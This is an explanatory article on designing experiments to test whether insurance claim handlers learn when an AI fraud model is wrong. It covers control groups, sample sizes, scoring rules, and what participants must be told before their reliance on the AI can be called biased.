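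Asking handlers for a first answer may change the behaviour that the insurer wants to measure, because they may look at the file more carefully or become attached to that answer. Schoeffer and colleagues raise the concern about attachment, and point out that many people at work never make an independent decision before they see the AI's advice. Yet 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked participants for such a decision.

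The size of the effect is uncertain. In an experiment on predicting rearrest, some people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and others saw it from the start. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues, who also reanalysed this experiment, question that comparison because the best achievable score differed between the groups. An insurer can measure the effect on its own staff by asking only some of them for a first answer.

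### Running the test

The insurer could run the test as follows:

1. Choose past claims that have reliable verdicts, that the developers didn't use to train the model, and that the handlers haven't seen.
2. Assign handlers at random to three groups. One decides without labels, one sees the label as soon as the claim opens, and one gives a first answer, sees the label and then gives a final answer.
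3. Tell all the handlers how common fraud is in the test and how their answers will be scored. Tell those who see labels how accurate the model is.
4. For every decision, save the claim, the label, any first answer, the final answer and the time taken.
5. Score the model alone on the same claims, then compare it with each group.
6. Ask the extra questions described below, on new claims.

Comparing the first two groups shows whether the labels help, and comparing the second with the third shows the effect of asking for a first answer. Comparing the groups' scores with the model's own shows whether the insurer would do better to use the model alone.

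The insurer needs about 860 decisions in each group, or roughly nine handlers deciding 100 claims each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 70% to 76%. It shouldn't give every handler the same few claims, because results in the used-car experiment varied a great deal from car to car and hardly at all from person to person. If ten handlers see the same 20 wrong labels, the insurer has 200 decisions but only 20 errors to generalise from.

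The number of wrong labels a handler sees limits what the insurer can learn about that handler. If a handler accepts 16 of 20 wrong labels, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Each person in the used-car experiment judged 16 cars and saw about four wrong verdicts, far too few to measure what an individual had learned.

Adding more wrong labels to fix this also changes the result. Suppose the insurer tests the handler on 60 right labels and 40 wrong ones. If the handler still accepts 90% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones, the score will be 62, and the labels will seem to do harm. The insurer can correct for this by weighting right and wrong labels by how often they occur in ordinary work, which brings the score back to 76. The correction fails if handlers notice the extra errors and start rejecting more labels, which is likely if they receive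 verdicts during the test.

### What handlers need to know before anyone calls them biased

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can't call people's decisions flawed unless participants saw enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision.

A handler who knows that the model is right 80% of the time also needs to know how common fraud is to work out whether to follow the label "fraud". If half of the claims are fraudulent and the model is equally accurate on fraudulent and honest claims, the label is right 80% of the time. If only 5 claims in 100 are fraudulent, the same model flags about 4 fraudulent claims and 19 honest ones, so the label is right only 17% of the time.

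Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from the survey by Lai and colleagues. In 39 of them, the task had a correct answer that was uncertain when people decided, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition to identify the best decision, and another 3 did so in some conditions. In 4 of the rest, the published description was too vague to tell.

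This undermines many claims that people are biased, but not the measurements. If people accept 16 of 20 wrong labels, that count is still valid, but whether they were wrong to accept them depends on what they knew. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can still show that a display raised accuracy. But it can't show that people without the display reasoned badly if the researchers scored them using information those people never had.

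With proper instructions, researchers can also look for the source of a mistake, and Hullman and colleagues list several. A handler may start with the wrong idea of how common fraud is, misread the display, adjust their estimate too much or too little, or choose badly despite having the right probability. The handler may also have misunderstood the task. Each problem needs a different remedy, and researchers can't tell them apart if the instructions are vague.

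This standard is demanding because an instruction sheet can never contain all of a handler's knowledge of plumbing. Hullman and colleagues suggest treating people's own predictions as part of the available information. The test is then whether the handler chose well between their first answer and the label, which is another reason to record the first answer.

What people know about the model can change the result as well as its interpretation. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who didn't know how accurate their AI adviser was tended to become less accurate by relying on weaker advisers. People who were told the adviser's accuracy relied on weaker advisers less and avoided the loss. Any accuracy figure given to participants should describe the cases in the test. Hullman and colleagues found studies in which people were told a model's general accuracy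 and then shown a selection of cases on which its accuracy was different.

#### Pay and scoring

Of the 39 studies, 14 paid everyone the same amount however well they did, as the used-car experiment did. People paid this way may still try hard, but they have less reason to study a difficult case. In the film-question experiments, even small stakes made people less willing to accept the AI's answer.

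Researchers must also judge the answers by the rule they gave the participants. Only 7 of the 39 studies clearly did this. Suppose an insurer tells handlers that missing a fraud is five times as bad as wrongly flagging an honest claim. A claim labelled "honest" still has a 20% chance of being fraudulent, so a novice who knows nothing else should flag it too. The novice will therefore flag every claim and be right on only 50. A researcher who counted correct answers would call this severe under-reliance, though the novice did what the insurer asked.

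### Ask about the errors directly

If handlers can see the model's label, asking them whether it is wrong is the same as asking them whether the claim is fraudulent. The insurer should therefore show handlers 100 new claims without the labels and ask them to mark the 20 that the model is most likely to get wrong.

A handler who marks claims at random will find about 4 of the 20 errors. The former plumber, who marks all the water claims, will find 8, which would happen by luck only about 2% of the time. The insurer should give the same test to handlers who have never seen the model's labels. If they also find 8, the plumber may have picked claims that look difficult. The insurer can also ask handlers to predict how many of the next 20 water claims the model will get right, since a handler may know the general pattern without being able to pick out individual errors.

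Asking handlers to predict the model's label is also useful. A handler who predicts the model's correct and incorrect labels equally well has learned the model's rule but not when the model is wrong.

The insurer should also leave the label off some claims, chosen at random, during ordinary work. If unaided scores rise, it should check which claims the handlers still get wrong. The novice who learned to imitate the model scored 74 without it, but repeated 18 of the model's 20 mistakes. Someone who had learned about fraud itself would have no reason to repeat so many.

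| Result, compared with handlers who never saw labels | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Higher score with labels, but no better at marking errors and no better without labels | The handler follows a more accurate model |
| Better at marking errors, but no better without labels | The handler has learned where this model fails |
| Better without labels, and repeats few of the model's mistakes | The handler has learned more about fraud |
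| Better without labels, but repeats most of the model's mistakes | The handler has learned the model's version of the task |
| Worse without labels | The handler has lost skill, or has stopped trying when no label appears |

A handler may show more than one of these results. Someone who has learned more about fraud will probably also get better at marking the model's errors, because they can see which claims it would misclassify.

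The insurer should repeat the test some months later, on new claims and without reminding the handlers what they learned. If the handlers can no longer mark the errors, the insurer should first check whether the model has changed. They may still remember the old model's errors but not know the new one's.

### Faults that hide learning

Most experiments end before people could learn much. The used-car experiment took participants about 17 minutes, and few earlier studies gave outcome feedback. When people in such a study show no sign of having learned about errors, that is weak evidence about handlers who use a model every day. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

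Artificial errors cause a different problem. Of the 22 studies in their review, 7 simulated the AI. If researchers make its errors random, there is no pattern to learn, and even an excellent learner will seem to have learned nothing. Researchers can also remove a clue that would normally be useful. Mishra and colleagues chose cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its photograph and specification verdicts agreed. People accepted its advice more often when they could see that the verdicts agreed. That didn't help them here, but it might be sensible with a system that makes more errors when its verdicts conflict.

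In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or online workers, who may not know enough to recognise an error or have much reason to look for one. An insurer should therefore test its own handlers.

Finally, an average over the whole test can hide learning. Suppose two handlers each see 40 wrong labels. One rejects 2 of the first 20 and 14 of the last 20, while the other rejects 8 of each 20. Both have rejected 16 of 40, but only the first shows signs of learning. The insurer should give each handler the claims in a different random order and report the results in blocks, separately for right and wrong labels. A handler who rejects more wrong labels in later blocks but also more right ones may only have become more suspicious of the model.
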